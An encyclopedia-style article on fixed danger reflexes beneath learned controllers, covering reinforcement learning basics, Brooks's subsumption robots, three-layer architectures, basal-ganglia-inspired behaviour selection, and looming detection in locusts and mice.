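# Fixed danger reflexes beneath learned controllers in robots, animals and artificial agents

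## What a reflex layer is and why an agent might need one

A reflex layer is a part of an agent that produces a fixed response to danger, whatever the rest of the agent has learned. The response comes from evolution in animals and from a designer in machines. A person who touches a hot pan pulls the hand back before deciding anything, and a robot vacuum cleaner that reaches the top of a staircase backs away even if its cleaning route leads straight on. The reflex layer lies beneath a learned controller, which handles nearly everything the agent does and keeps changing with experience. Roboticists have built such layers since Rodney Brooks's machines of the 1980s, and neuroscientists study natural ones in the defensive behaviour of animals and people.

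Suppose a small wheeled robot fetches things around an office. It has a camera, a gripper, a forward-facing range sensor and a bumper. Through practice, its controller has learned to find a cup or a stapler, drive to it, pick it up and carry it to a desk. Its designers also gave it one response that practice cannot change. The range sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking, and the robot divides the distance by the speed to get the time left before contact. When that time drops below half a second, or when the bumper is pressed, the robot brakes and reverses about twenty centimetres before the learned controller can drive the wheels again.

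### Policy, reward, value and reinforcement learning

The learned controller is a policy. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, defines a policy as roughly a mapping from the states an agent perceives to the actions it takes. In the fetch robot, the policy turns the latest camera image and wheel speeds into the next command to the wheels and gripper. A policy can be a lookup table or a large neural network. It can also be partly random, choosing "forward" with 90% probability and "left" with 10%.

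Reward is the single number the agent receives at each step, and it defines the task. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same book, Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty soda cans and suggest giving it +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into things. The fetch robot could similarly receive +1 for delivering an object, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The collision penalty changes what the robot will tend to do later, but the stop response controls the wheels immediately and would work just as well if the penalty were zero.

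Value is the total reward an agent can expect from a given point onward. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ⋯. The fetch robot gets no reward for being in an empty corridor, but the corridor has a high value if it leads to the room with the cups. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

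Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, by trying actions and observing the results. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review covering both animals and machines, uses Q-learning as its standard example. After each action, the agent computes a prediction error, which is the reward it just got, plus γ times the best value now available, minus the value it had expected. It then adds a small fraction of this error to its old estimate. Suppose the fetch robot expects 0.8 from cutting close to a door frame, hits the frame (−1), and ends up where the best available value is 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the error is −1 + 0.45 − 0.8 = −1.35, and with a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.665. One collision makes the manoeuvre only slightly less attractive, so the robot may need quite a few more before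 it goes round the frame. It must also keep trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

### Trigger, response and arbiter

An override happens when the reflex layer replaces, blocks or alters the action the policy proposed. It has three parts. The trigger is the signal and threshold that set it off, here the half-second limit or the bumper switch. The response is the fixed act, here braking and backing up. The arbiter is the rule that sets how much control each layer has while both are issuing commands.

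Commercial machines already have all of this. iRobot's *Reflexes*, a documentation page for its Create 3 robot, lists nine reflexes that take priority over any user command while they run. Three of them cover the three kinds of override.

| Create 3 reflex | Trigger | Response | Effect on the user's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | The robot detects a drop | It moves away until it has cleared the drop | Replaces it |
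| Dock avoidance (off by default) | The robot is close to its dock and tries to move towards it | Forward motion stops | Blocks part of it |
| Proximity slowdown | Infrared sensors detect a near obstacle | Speed falls | Alters it |

The list also includes a "reflex" unrelated to danger, which recalibrates the gyroscope while the robot stands still. These responses are fixed in the sense that the robot's experience doesn't change them, but users can switch each one off.

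The arbiter is easy to miss in a machine like this because it is just a rule about which system takes priority. It is more visible in other designs. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) models human avoidance with a weight between the two systems, which sets how much a tendency to withdraw counts against the learned preference for an action. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the reflex's joint movement to the policy's command on a humanoid robot, so that both act on the same joints at once.

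### Reflexes, Pavlovian responses and learned emergency policies

Writers use the word "reflex" for mechanisms that differ in what learning can change, and much confusion follows.

In the simplest case, both the trigger and the response are fixed. When something painful strikes a foot, the leg bends away, and the circuit responsible lies entirely in the spinal cord, according to *Assessing signs of central sensitization*, a review of pain measures. *The flexion synergy, mother of all synergies and father of new models* reports one common definition, which puts the early part of the response at 40 to 60 milliseconds after the stimulus and a later part at 85 to 120. The brain also regulates these spinal pathways, a finding that *Integration of bilateral nociceptive inputs tunes spinal and cerebral responses* credits to the physiologist Lundberg and his group. Recordings in *Noxious radiant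 heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* are consistent with this. Laser heat produced clear muscle responses from about 250 milliseconds in people with spinal cord injuries, but only faint ones, after more than a second, in people without. So "fixed" here means that the person does not learn the movement by being rewarded for it, although the brain can strengthen or weaken the reflex.

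In a Pavlovian response, a learned prediction triggers the fixed act. Suppose the fetch robot had a second component that learned which sounds come before collisions. After several collisions that followed the squeak of a certain door, the squeak would trigger the same brake-and-reverse with nothing yet in front of the sensor. The model of Mahajan and colleagues works this way. It learns how much punishment to expect in each state, and that expectation triggers a withdrawal response fixed by evolution. Such a response can persist even when it is counterproductive. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* notes that cues that predict punishment hold animals back from approaching even where holding back lowers their net reward.

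An emergency policy can also be learned. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *REBot*, describe "reflexive evasion" in a four-legged robot that leaps or crouches away from fast objects, but they trained the evasive movements by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Fixed rules switch the robot into an avoidance stage when an obstacle's velocity points towards it, and into a recovery stage when body tilt, joint speed or body height crosses a set limit. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, used a learned trigger as well. A small neural network monitors a humanoid's joints and balance for signs of an unavoidable fall, then switches control to a second learned policy that limits the damage. In their tests this cut peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls. *BARE* (2026) combines fixed rules that select a reference motion for dodging with a learned policy that corrects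 it joint by joint.

Whether such a policy counts as a reflex layer depends on the learner being considered. If nobody retrains it on the rewards of the fetching task, it is as fixed a part of the body for the fetching policy as a hard-wired brake would be. It may still fail in situations that its own training barely covered.

### Why an agent might need a fixed layer

People usually justify a reflex layer by its speed. The humanoid policy that Wang and colleagues used updates 50 times a second, so up to 20 milliseconds can pass before it starts to process a touch, while their reflex reaches the motors within 10. They tested the effect of this wait by delaying an otherwise identical reflex by 20 milliseconds. The undelayed version lowered the first peak of force by 34.1% and cut the impulse (force added up over the time of contact) from 0.2632 to 0.1225 newton-seconds.

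Larger policies are slower. Many current robots run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports measured times of 150 and 206 milliseconds for a single inference in two of these models. The robot usually carries out several movements from one sequence before it uses the next inference, and *React When You Need To* (2026) notes that this limits its ability to respond to a change partway through. The network is only part of the delay. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), camera capture and readout took about 50 milliseconds, the model took 62, and the motors took another 15 to follow the command. In sequence, these delays total about 127 milliseconds, during which a fetch robot moving at one metre per second travels nearly 13 centimetres.

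The need for speed is a reason to keep the path from sensor to motor short, but a short path can be learned. The learned fall detector of Meng and colleagues, for example, runs in under half a millisecond. Fixing the response therefore needs a justification other than speed.

One possible reason an agent might need a reflex layer is that some mistakes end the learning. Park, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampus-Inspired Cognitive Architecture (HICA) for Operant Conditioning*, imagine a rabbit meeting its first wolf. If it had to learn how to respond by trial and error, it would not survive to use what it learned. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes the same argument about a kitchen robot, which must know beforehand what it must not do. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) provides theoretical support. It shows that agents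 guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any environment must keep trying everything, so each is eventually either destroyed or left unable to cause its own destruction.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a problem close to the fetch robot's. At each step an agent sees a situation x and either commits to a policy it already has or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited, and the policy is known to be good only in familiar situations. Let ‖x‖ measure how unfamiliar x is, and suppose committing gives a reward of 1 − L‖x‖, where L sets how quickly the reward falls as unfamiliarity grows. Compared with the best choice, an agent that always commits on its first step then has an expected loss of at least L·E‖x‖ − 1, where E‖x‖ is the average unfamiliarity. If very unfamiliar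 situations are common enough to make that average infinite, the expected loss is infinite too. That condition is extreme, and the result is best read as a warning about exploring without regard to how unfamiliar the situation is. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm, however cautious, can make its average loss per step shrink to zero in all cases.

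The stop response gives the fetch robot something like the option to abstain. The likeness is imperfect because, in the model, abstaining is safe by assumption, but stopping in front of a forklift is not.

An agent's behavior can also be shaped by fatal mistakes it never makes itself. Xu and colleagues let simulated robots take the hits, and Meng and colleagues generated 81,920 simulated trajectories that included falls. Evolution similarly shaped rabbits' responses through the deaths of other rabbits. A fixed response may therefore reflect a good deal of learning from the failures of other individuals or a designer's earlier prototypes. The argument that agents need reflexes because some mistakes are fatal is strongest where no simulator can reproduce those mistakes well enough.

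The remaining concern is whether the policy is reliable in situations it has not encountered. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested vision-language-action policies under disturbances such as delayed actions and distracting objects, and the policies kept only 50 to 65% of their normal success rate. Corrupted camera images can reduce success even further. In *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), one policy succeeded in 96% of trials with clean images, 11% at the third of four levels of corruption, and none at the fourth. A failed task does not necessarily mean that the robot hit anybody, but these results do mean that good performance in the office where a robot trained is poor evidence of how it will perform in a smoky corridor.

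A bumper switch does not depend on the camera image, and a designer can test its one rule in most of the conditions it will meet. The fixed layer is therefore more predictable than the learned policy, but its designer still has to guess what the dangers will be, and it can fail outside the tested conditions. For example, iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides* warns that a robot driven faster than its default speed may not stop in time when it detects a cliff.

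### Who wins, what it costs and what learning does in return

Putting a fixed layer under a learned one raises three questions. The first is how to resolve conflicts between their commands. If the fetch robot's policy commands it to drive through a doorway but the range sensor registers the door frame as a collision, some rule has to determine whether the wheels turn forwards, backwards or at a speed in between.

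Second, the override can prevent safe actions. If the doorway is narrow, a half-second threshold may keep the robot out of a room it could have entered safely. The robot may never learn this, because backing away doesn't show what would have happened if it had driven on.

The third is how learning responds to the reflex. The fetching policy keeps adapting to a body that sometimes brakes by itself. It might learn to slow down early, so that the reflex rarely fires. It might equally learn to drive at full speed towards every desk and rely on the reflex to stop, or to counteract the reverse movement as if it were a wheel fault.

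## Layered robots with fixed priorities and with a central selector

A designer can wire a robot so that when a reflex and another part of the robot send conflicting commands, one signal always replaces the other. Rodney Brooks's mobile robots of the 1980s worked this way. The other option is to have a central circuit choose, from moment to moment, which of the competing behaviours controls the wheels. A group at the University of Sheffield proposed in 1999 that structures deep in the vertebrate brain select behaviours this way, and later put a model of those structures into a robot.

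In both lines of work, engineers first wrote the behaviours by hand, without learning, so the early robots are evidence about how to arbitrate among fixed behaviours. In an experiment from October 2026, robots with fixed reflexes and an evolved neural network under the same selector did worse than robots with the network alone.

### The modules of Brooks's robot

In most mobile robots of the mid-1980s, one program turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a second made a plan from the model, and a third carried out the plan. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the work by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 sends it towards distant places that look reachable. The scheme went up to level 7, where the robot would reason about how objects behave, but in 1986 Brooks had finished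 only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. Brooks debugged each level before adding the next and did not change it afterwards.

The robot was about 43 centimetres across and carried a ring of twelve sonars. Each level consists of modules, which are small programs that are always in one of a few named states and change state when a message arrives or a time limit expires. Modules send each other messages along fixed connections that Brooks called wires. An input holds only the latest message, and messages often get lost.

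Suppose someone walks up to the robot while only level 0 is running. The Sonar module throws out invalid readings and produces a map of the obstacles around the robot. Feelforce treats every obstacle on the map as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. Leaving out a scaling constant, the total is

F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the distance to obstacle i and uᵢ is the direction towards it. A person half a metre in front pushes with 4 units and a wall one metre behind pushes back with 1, which leaves 3 units pointing backwards. Runaway monitors this total. When it becomes large enough, Runaway sends the Turn module a command to face a certain way and travel a certain distance. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command to Forward, which drives.

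Turn ignores all new commands until Forward has finished, so if a second person steps into the robot's path while it is fleeing from the first, Runaway can't change its course. But whenever the map shows something dead ahead, the Collide module sends a message along a separate "halt" line to Forward, which stops the robot in the middle of the movement. Collide sends this message whether or not the robot is moving, and it has no effect if the robot is standing still.

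Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander produces a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid treats that heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes from Feelforce. The resulting direction is usually roughly the same as Wander's heading, but bends around nearby obstacles. If the resulting movement would take less than a second, Avoid drops it. Otherwise it sends a command to Turn.

### Suppression and inhibition

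Runaway and Avoid now both send commands to Turn, and these commands may conflict. Brooks provided two ways to resolve such conflicts. In suppression, a message from one module replaces the normal messages at another module's input and blocks them for a set time. In inhibition, a message blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it.

Avoid suppresses the command input of Turn, with a time constant of 20.0 in Brooks's code. Runaway keeps calculating during that time, but its commands never reach the wheels. In level 2, a module called Whenlook inhibits wandering when the robot has been idle for a few seconds, so that the robot stays still while it looks for a corridor to follow.

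A long time constant is risky because if Avoid sends one command and then breaks down, it still blocks Runaway from controlling the wheels until the time runs out. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which a higher layer must send messages continuously to keep control. Each message lasts for two ticks of the robot's clock, and a tick was 0.04 seconds in most of the robots. A higher layer that stops sending messages therefore loses control of the wheels in about 0.08 seconds, and the layer beneath takes over again.

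### The reflex rules by default

In such a robot, higher layers can replace the output of lower ones, but lower layers cannot interrupt higher ones (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999, *The Basal Ganglia*). The bottom layer, Runaway, therefore drives the robot only when Avoid sends no command, even though Runaway is the layer that deals with danger.

This is safe in Brooks's robot because Avoid includes the pushes from Feelforce in its own sum, so the higher layer replaces the fleeing reflex but does the same job a little better. The wiring does not guarantee this. If Avoid were replaced with a learned controller that ignored Feelforce, the new controller's commands would still suppress Runaway, and the robot would no longer turn away from an approaching person.

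Brooks reports that the halt reflex went on operating "autonomously and unchanged" underneath the wandering layer. Its message enters at Forward, after the point where Avoid takes over the input to Turn, and no wire from level 1 connects to it. Halting therefore overrides the higher layer, while Runaway, which also belongs to level 0, does not. A reflex's priority in this design depends on where its wire joins the path to the motors, and a designer could also add a wire that suppressed the halt line.

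Brooks's later robots Tom and Jerry used the same arrangement. They were toy cars with four infrared sensors each, and their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The top layer made the car chase moving objects, and the lowest layer stopped it when something ahead was too close. Together, the two layers made the car follow its target at a short distance, although neither contained an instruction to do so.

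The office fetch robot described earlier brakes and reverses before its learned controller can drive again. Its reflex is stronger than it would be under Brooks's scheme, where the fetching policy could replace the command to reverse and only the brake would be certain to take effect.

### What the robot did and where it got stuck

With level 0 alone, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people working together could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. It hit no fixed or moving obstacles over a number of hours, though Brooks adds that the moving ones were deliberately slow. With level 1 added, it set off in random directions and tended to overshoot, ending up close enough to obstacles to trigger Runaway. Brooks remarked that the robot might use these events to adjust its own parameters, which would have made the reflex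 a source of training signals, but he did not try it.

Level 2 was meant to find corridors with stereo cameras. Brooks had not finished that part, so the robot used sonar to pick out the most distant point in the room. It took a detour when people walked in front of it but still reached its goal, sometimes by squeezing between closely spaced obstacles.

The robot got stuck when a sonar error placed the goal on the far side of a wall. Suppose the goal pulls with a force of 4 units and the wall, half a metre ahead, pushes back with 4 units. The sum is zero, so Avoid sends no command and the robot sits still. Whenlook freed the robot by detecting that it was idle and starting a new search for a corridor. Adding a goal to a reflex can thus cause a standstill that neither would cause alone, and a third module is needed to end it.

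In these trials, the design worked in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. Brooks did not compare it with another controller under the same conditions, so the trials are not evidence that fixed priorities prevent more collisions than other arrangements.

### Switching reflexes on and off, and the move to three layers

Payton's 1986 design for an autonomous land vehicle gave the upper levels a different kind of control over reflexes. The vehicle had a library of reflexive strategies, each specialised for a particular need. All levels ran in parallel. Lower modules handled whatever needed the quickest response, while higher modules combined more sensor data and switched individual reflexes on or off. The higher modules could therefore choose reflexes to suit the terrain without having to react quickly themselves. However, a reflex gives no protection while it is switched off.

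In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat places Payton among several researchers who, in the mid-1980s, looked for a better way to carry out plans in a changing world. The most famous result was Brooks's subsumption architecture. It made robots fast and good at avoiding collisions, but in Gat's view it then reached the limit of what it could do. The most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, was built to collect empty soda cans from offices, and Gat found no record that it ever completed the whole task without a fault. Gat developed a rival design, but grants that Herbert's task was harder than those of the more reliable robots that followed.

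Hartley and Pipitone, two engineers who tried subsumption, reported in 1991 that the layers were too entangled. Because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, a small change to a low-level behaviour could force them to redesign the whole controller. They also objected to giving higher layers priority over lower ones: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

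At least three groups then independently developed control systems with three parts. Gat calls these parts the controller, which connects sensors to motors with little or no memory; the sequencer, which records what has happened and selects the controller's next behaviour; and the deliberator, which does slow work such as planning a route.

Gat explains the division by how stored information goes wrong. A plan can be out of date before the robot finishes making it if, for example, a cart blocks the corridor. A robot with no memory avoids that problem but can drive into a smooth wall, because the wall may reflect the sonar pulse away and disappear from the readings. The three-part design keeps predictions in the deliberator and memories in the sequencer, so neither can delay the fast loop or give it stale information.

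One of these robots, Alfred, shows where a danger reflex fits. Its controller ran a safety rule at all times, whatever the sequencer had selected. It applied the first line that matched:

1. After a collision while moving forward, back up slowly for a few seconds.
2. After a collision while moving backward, stop for a few seconds.
3. With an obstacle in the zone close to the front, stop.
4. With an obstacle in the zone further out, slow down.
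5. Otherwise, speed up gradually to the maximum.

Alfred slowed down after a single sonar reading of an obstacle and returned to full speed only after several clear readings in a row. It therefore slowed reliably in cluttered places even though its sonars often missed things. When an obstacle stood directly ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing between left and right, so it stopped and left the choice to the sequencer, which swung the robot from side to side in widening turns until it found a way forward.

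The controller had to remember the collision for the few seconds it spent backing up, which Gat's guidelines allow because the memory soon expires. Gat would still have preferred to put the collision response in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by the time it detected one, the drive mechanism was already under strain. Stopping would not have relieved the strain, so Gat put the backing-up movement in the controller, where it would start soonest.

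At a 1993 robot contest, Alfred came second in an event that required escaping from a furnished room and was the only robot to finish another event, which required finding a way through a maze. These results come from one robot at one contest and reflect its whole design, not just the safety rule. Gat also notes that three-layer architectures largely ignore learning.

### Selection by salience

The Sheffield group objected that subsumption requires the designer to fix the order of priority beforehand, which gets harder with every added layer. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered Control Architectures in Robots and Vertebrates*, still found subsumption a good description of much of the brain. Fast defensive reactions in the lower parts of the brain keep working unless higher parts hold them back, as they do when people sit still while a dentist drills. They claimed that the basal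 ganglia, a group of connected structures at the base of the forebrain and in the midbrain, also give the brain a more flexible selector.

Redgrave and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, a number for how urgent it is at the moment. Salience depends on what is outside the animal, such as food, and on its internal state, such as hunger. The behaviour with the highest salience gets the muscles. In a robot, the simplest version is a weighted sum:

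salience = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ⋯

where each x is a sensor reading or an internal state and each w is its weight for that behaviour. A fetch robot built this way might give the stop response a weight of 0.9 on "obstacle ahead" and the fetching policy a weight of 0.5 on "cup in view". With both signals at 1, stopping wins. With the obstacle signal at 0.4, stopping has a salience of only 0.36, and the robot drives on.

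Danger needs special treatment because the first sign of a predator may be a faint rustle, while the food in front of the animal is a strong stimulus. Redgrave and colleagues therefore argue that the brain has to amplify weak signs of threat, partly according to context, until they can interrupt whatever the animal is doing. They expect evolution to set the amount of amplification for the species and reinforcement learning to adjust it in each individual. A defensive act can then be completely fixed while its chance of being selected changes with experience.

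In their account of the circuit, the output structures of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits the brain regions that produce movement. Each region that could direct an action sends its command towards the muscles and signals to the basal ganglia. The strongest of these signals switches off the inhibition on its own path and maintains or increases the inhibition on the others. The circuit thus releases a movement that another part of the brain has already prepared.

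Drug experiments support the idea that the basal ganglia act as a gate. When researchers lifted the basal ganglia's inhibition from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that turns the head towards things, rats could not resist turning to whatever touched their whiskers, and biting it if they could. If the inhibition stays on everywhere, an animal hardly moves, and only especially strong stimuli can make it move. These findings show that the basal ganglia can release and block actions, including some very simple ones, but not that they must release every reflex. Redgrave and colleagues say that selection probably happens at many levels of the nervous system.

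One argument for a central selector is that it needs fewer connections. A robot could also select a behaviour by having each one inhibit all the others, but n behaviours would then need n(n − 1) connections. A central selector needs one connection from each behaviour and one back, or 2n in total. For five behaviours, that is 10 connections instead of 20, and for twenty it is 40 instead of 380.

A selector must also avoid dithering, or switching back and forth between two behaviours with nearly equal salience. A fetch robot near a door frame might repeatedly brake, which makes the obstacle less urgent, and then drive, which makes it more urgent. A designer can counter this by giving the current winner a small advantage. The advantage also makes that behaviour harder to interrupt, so it has to be smaller than the salience of a real emergency.

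In *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006) tested such a model in a robot six centimetres across. They based the task on observations of hungry rats, which at first keep to the walls of an unfamiliar box and only later carry food from the middle to a corner. The robot had five behaviours: looking for cylinders, picking one up, looking for a wall, following a wall, and putting a cylinder down in a lit corner. The salience of each depended on what the sensors detected, on simulated hunger and fear, and in some cases on a "busy" signal. When picking up a cylinder, the robot had to back away to make room for its arm and generally lost sight of the cylinder. Without the extra salience from the busy signal, it might have abandoned the pickup halfway through.

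The model produced sensible sequences of behaviour under a wide range of conditions. When several behaviours had high salience at once, the robot's behaviour started to break down in ways that resembled animals in conflict. This is a concern for using such a selector for safety, because a robot that meets danger during an important task would have two behaviours with high salience at once. The experiment did not test this directly, since none of the five behaviours was an emergency response. The researchers also set all the weights by hand.

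### Innate reflexes around an evolved network

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, put a neural network into this kind of selector, alongside fixed behaviours. Montes-Gonzalez had worked on the 2006 robot and wanted to know whether innate reflexes would help. The reflexes could plausibly have handled obstacles, leaving the network free to master the rest of the task.

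The task used two simulated robots in a square arena one metre on each side. A circular feeding zone with a radius of ten centimetres lay somewhere on the floor, and a robot could detect it only while on top of it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could sense the direction it came from. The score was the fraction of a 60-second episode that each robot spent in the feeding zone, averaged over the two. The robots earned nothing for signalling or for approaching each other.

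Each robot's network had 1,768 parameters and a small memory. An evolutionary algorithm set the parameters by testing 48 candidates in each of 150 generations and building the next generation from the best. The networks therefore did not learn during an episode, but selection for success at the task, rather than a designer, shaped their behaviour.

The network controlled the wheels alone in some conditions and competed with fixed behaviours in a model of the basal ganglia in the others. One fixed behaviour explored by driving forward with random turns, and another turned the robot away from the nearest obstacle. One version also had a fixed behaviour that stopped the robot on food. Montes-Gonzalez either set the selector's weights by hand or evolved them together with the network, then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new episodes.

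| Controller | Fixed behaviours | Runs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | None | 3 | 0.587 |
| Network in selector, evolved priorities | Explore, avoid | 3 | 0.362 |
| Network in selector, hand-set priorities | Explore, avoid, eat | 1 | 0.336 |
| Network in selector, hand-set priorities | Explore, avoid | 1 | 0.257 |

The difference between the first two rows is about 13.5 more seconds on the food per robot per episode. It is also consistent, since the worst of the three runs with the network alone scored higher (0.574) than the best run with evolved priorities (0.369). The hand-set versions had one run each, so the gap between them could be due to chance. In a further run, a network alone that received the direction and distance of the food scored 0.928, which shows that much of the difficulty lay in finding the food.

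When the priorities could evolve, three of them moved the same way in every run.

| Weight in the selector | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle signal on avoidance | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Obstacle signal on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Hunger on exploration | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Network's bid on avoidance | 0.0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

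The first two rows together determine how much an obstacle shifts the balance from the network towards avoidance. With the hand-set weights, each unit of obstacle signal adds 0.9 to avoidance and subtracts 0.3 from the network, a shift of 1.2. After evolution the shift was 0.99, 0.63 and 0.52. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that evolution weakened the reflexes and transferred control to the network.

The last row complicates this. The network can raise or lower the salience of the behaviours through an output called its "bid". In the first two runs, a high bid also made avoidance more likely, but in the third it made avoidance much less likely. Evolution may therefore have made the reflex depend less on obstacles and more on the network, without necessarily weakening it overall.

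Two explanations for the poor scores have some support. The first is that the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, even when both robots needed to share a small feeding zone. With hand-set priorities and no eating behaviour, the two were on the food together only 4.9% of the time, and avoidance took over in 12% of the steps a robot spent on food with its partner close by. But avoidance immediately preceded only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food. The second explanation, which seems to account for more of the loss, is that the fixed behaviours interrupted the network's search elsewhere in the arena. They controlled the robot in about a third of all steps, nearly always away from the food.

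Much of that interference may have come from the exploring behaviour, which is not a response to danger. The experiment did not test avoidance alone, so its results can't separate the effect of a danger reflex from that of a random walk that keeps interrupting.

The arena also contained nothing dangerous. Collisions lowered a robot's score only by wasting time, so the avoidance reflex had few benefits to offset its drawbacks. If collisions had broken the robots, evolution might have raised the weight of 0.9 instead of lowering it. The result is good evidence that a reflex designed for a lone robot can interfere with a task that requires closeness, and that selection for the task will then change the priorities if they are able to evolve. It does not show whether designers should leave the reflex out of a robot that works near stairs or people.

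The evidence comes from one task in simulation, with one type of network and between one and three runs per condition. In the robots with evolved priorities, the selector could have reduced the fixed behaviours to almost nothing, which should have brought the scores close to those of the network alone. But after 150 generations the network was in control only 38 to 69% of the time. A longer search might have closed more of the gap.

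In a separate test, the selector behaved as the theory predicts. With two behaviours tied and some noise in the input, it switched between them twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that picked the larger number switched 500 times. As a next step, Montes-Gonzalez suggests using the selector to choose among several learned proposals, with no fixed reflexes in the competition.

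## What sets the reflex off: detection, thresholds and false alarms

A reflex's trigger has to fire quickly, so it usually relies on one or two simple signals and ignores most of what the agent could find out about the danger. As a result, it is often wrong. Mice, for example, run for shelter when a dark disc expands on a screen above their cage, although the disc can't hurt them.

Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, report that the smell of a predator, a shadow moving overhead or an ultrasonic call is enough by itself to make rodents defend themselves without any learning. Reactions to a looming shadow can begin after only 250 milliseconds, which suggests that the brain does little processing first. Touch can also be a trigger, as in the humanoid of Wang and colleagues.

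In fish, a large neuron called the Mauthner cell receives signals directly from the nerve of the inner ear and activates the muscles on the opposite side of the body, so an escape can start within milliseconds. In mice, the retina connects directly to the superior colliculus, which connects directly to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that organises freezing, flight and other fixed defensive acts. But the review *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* stresses that animals often detect a predator well before they flee, and sometimes don't flee at all, so something between detection and flight must set a threshold.

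### Time to contact from a growing image

The office fetch robot needs its range sensor to work out the time left before contact, but a camera can provide the same number without measuring distance or speed. Suppose an object of width w is at distance d and approaches at a constant speed v. While the object still looks small, the angle it fills in the image, in radians, is about

θ = w / d

Because d shrinks by v metres every second, the angle grows at the rate

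dθ/dt = wv / d²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels the width:

θ / (dθ/dt) = d / v

Dividing the angle an object fills in the robot's view by the rate at which that angle grows gives the time to contact. A chair half a metre wide, five metres ahead of a robot moving at two metres per second, fills 0.1 radians (almost 6 degrees) and grows by 0.04 radians per second. The ratio is 2.5 seconds, the same as five metres divided by two metres per second. A wardrobe twice as wide, twice as far away and approaching twice as fast would produce the same angle and growth rate, so the robot can calculate the time to contact without knowing an object's size, distance or speed.

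The approximation gets worse at close range. When the object fills 90 degrees of the view, the ratio gives a time that is 57% too long, and a robot that relied on it would brake late. For a flat object straight ahead, using sin θ instead of θ in the numerator removes this error.

Distant objects cause a different problem, because their images hardly grow. A pedestrian half a metre wide, 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, is 2.5 seconds away, just like the chair. But at 30 frames per second, the image grows by only 0.00013 radians between frames. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, that is about a quarter of a pixel, so a little noise can hide the growth or imitate it. The formula also assumes a constant speed, but a falling branch accelerates. And an object's image grows as it comes closer even if it will pass safely to one side.

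### Looming detectors modelled on the locust

Locusts have a neuron behind each eye, the lobula giant movement detector, that responds strongly to approaching objects and only weakly to objects that recede or pass by. Engineers have modelled this neuron without programming in the ratio above. In their models, each patch of the image that changes in brightness sends out excitation and, after a short delay, inhibits the patches around it. The edges of an approaching object move outwards faster and faster, so the excitation outruns the inhibition, and the summed activity rises steeply and crosses a threshold shortly before contact. A separate inhibition silences the detector when most of the image changes at once, as happens when the robot turns.

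Around 2000, Blanchard, Rind and Verschure ran such a model on a miniature wheeled robot with a camera. The robot detected obstacles reliably over an eightfold range of speeds. The detector needs little computation and no list of known objects, but it depends on visible edges, so it may give no signal before the robot touches a plain white wall in even light.

### The threshold in the mouse midbrain

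Evans, Stempel and colleagues looked for the point in the mouse brain where a detected threat becomes a decision to run. *Fright and flight* (2018), an account by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, where they finished the work, describes their methods. They showed mice fast-approaching shadows that imitated a bird of prey and varied the conditions to make escape more or less likely. During these trials, they recorded from neurons with head-mounted microscopes and silicon probes. They also used a chemical method to switch off only the connection between the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, and built a computational model of the behaviour.

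Activity in the superior colliculus reflected the level of threat, whereas activity in the periaqueductal grey represented only the part above the threshold and made the mouse run. The connection between them is weak and fails most of the time, so a brief or faint threat rarely triggers an escape. Only high, sustained activity in the colliculus does. Switching off the connection supported the conclusion that the threshold lies in this connection, which recordings alone could not have established.

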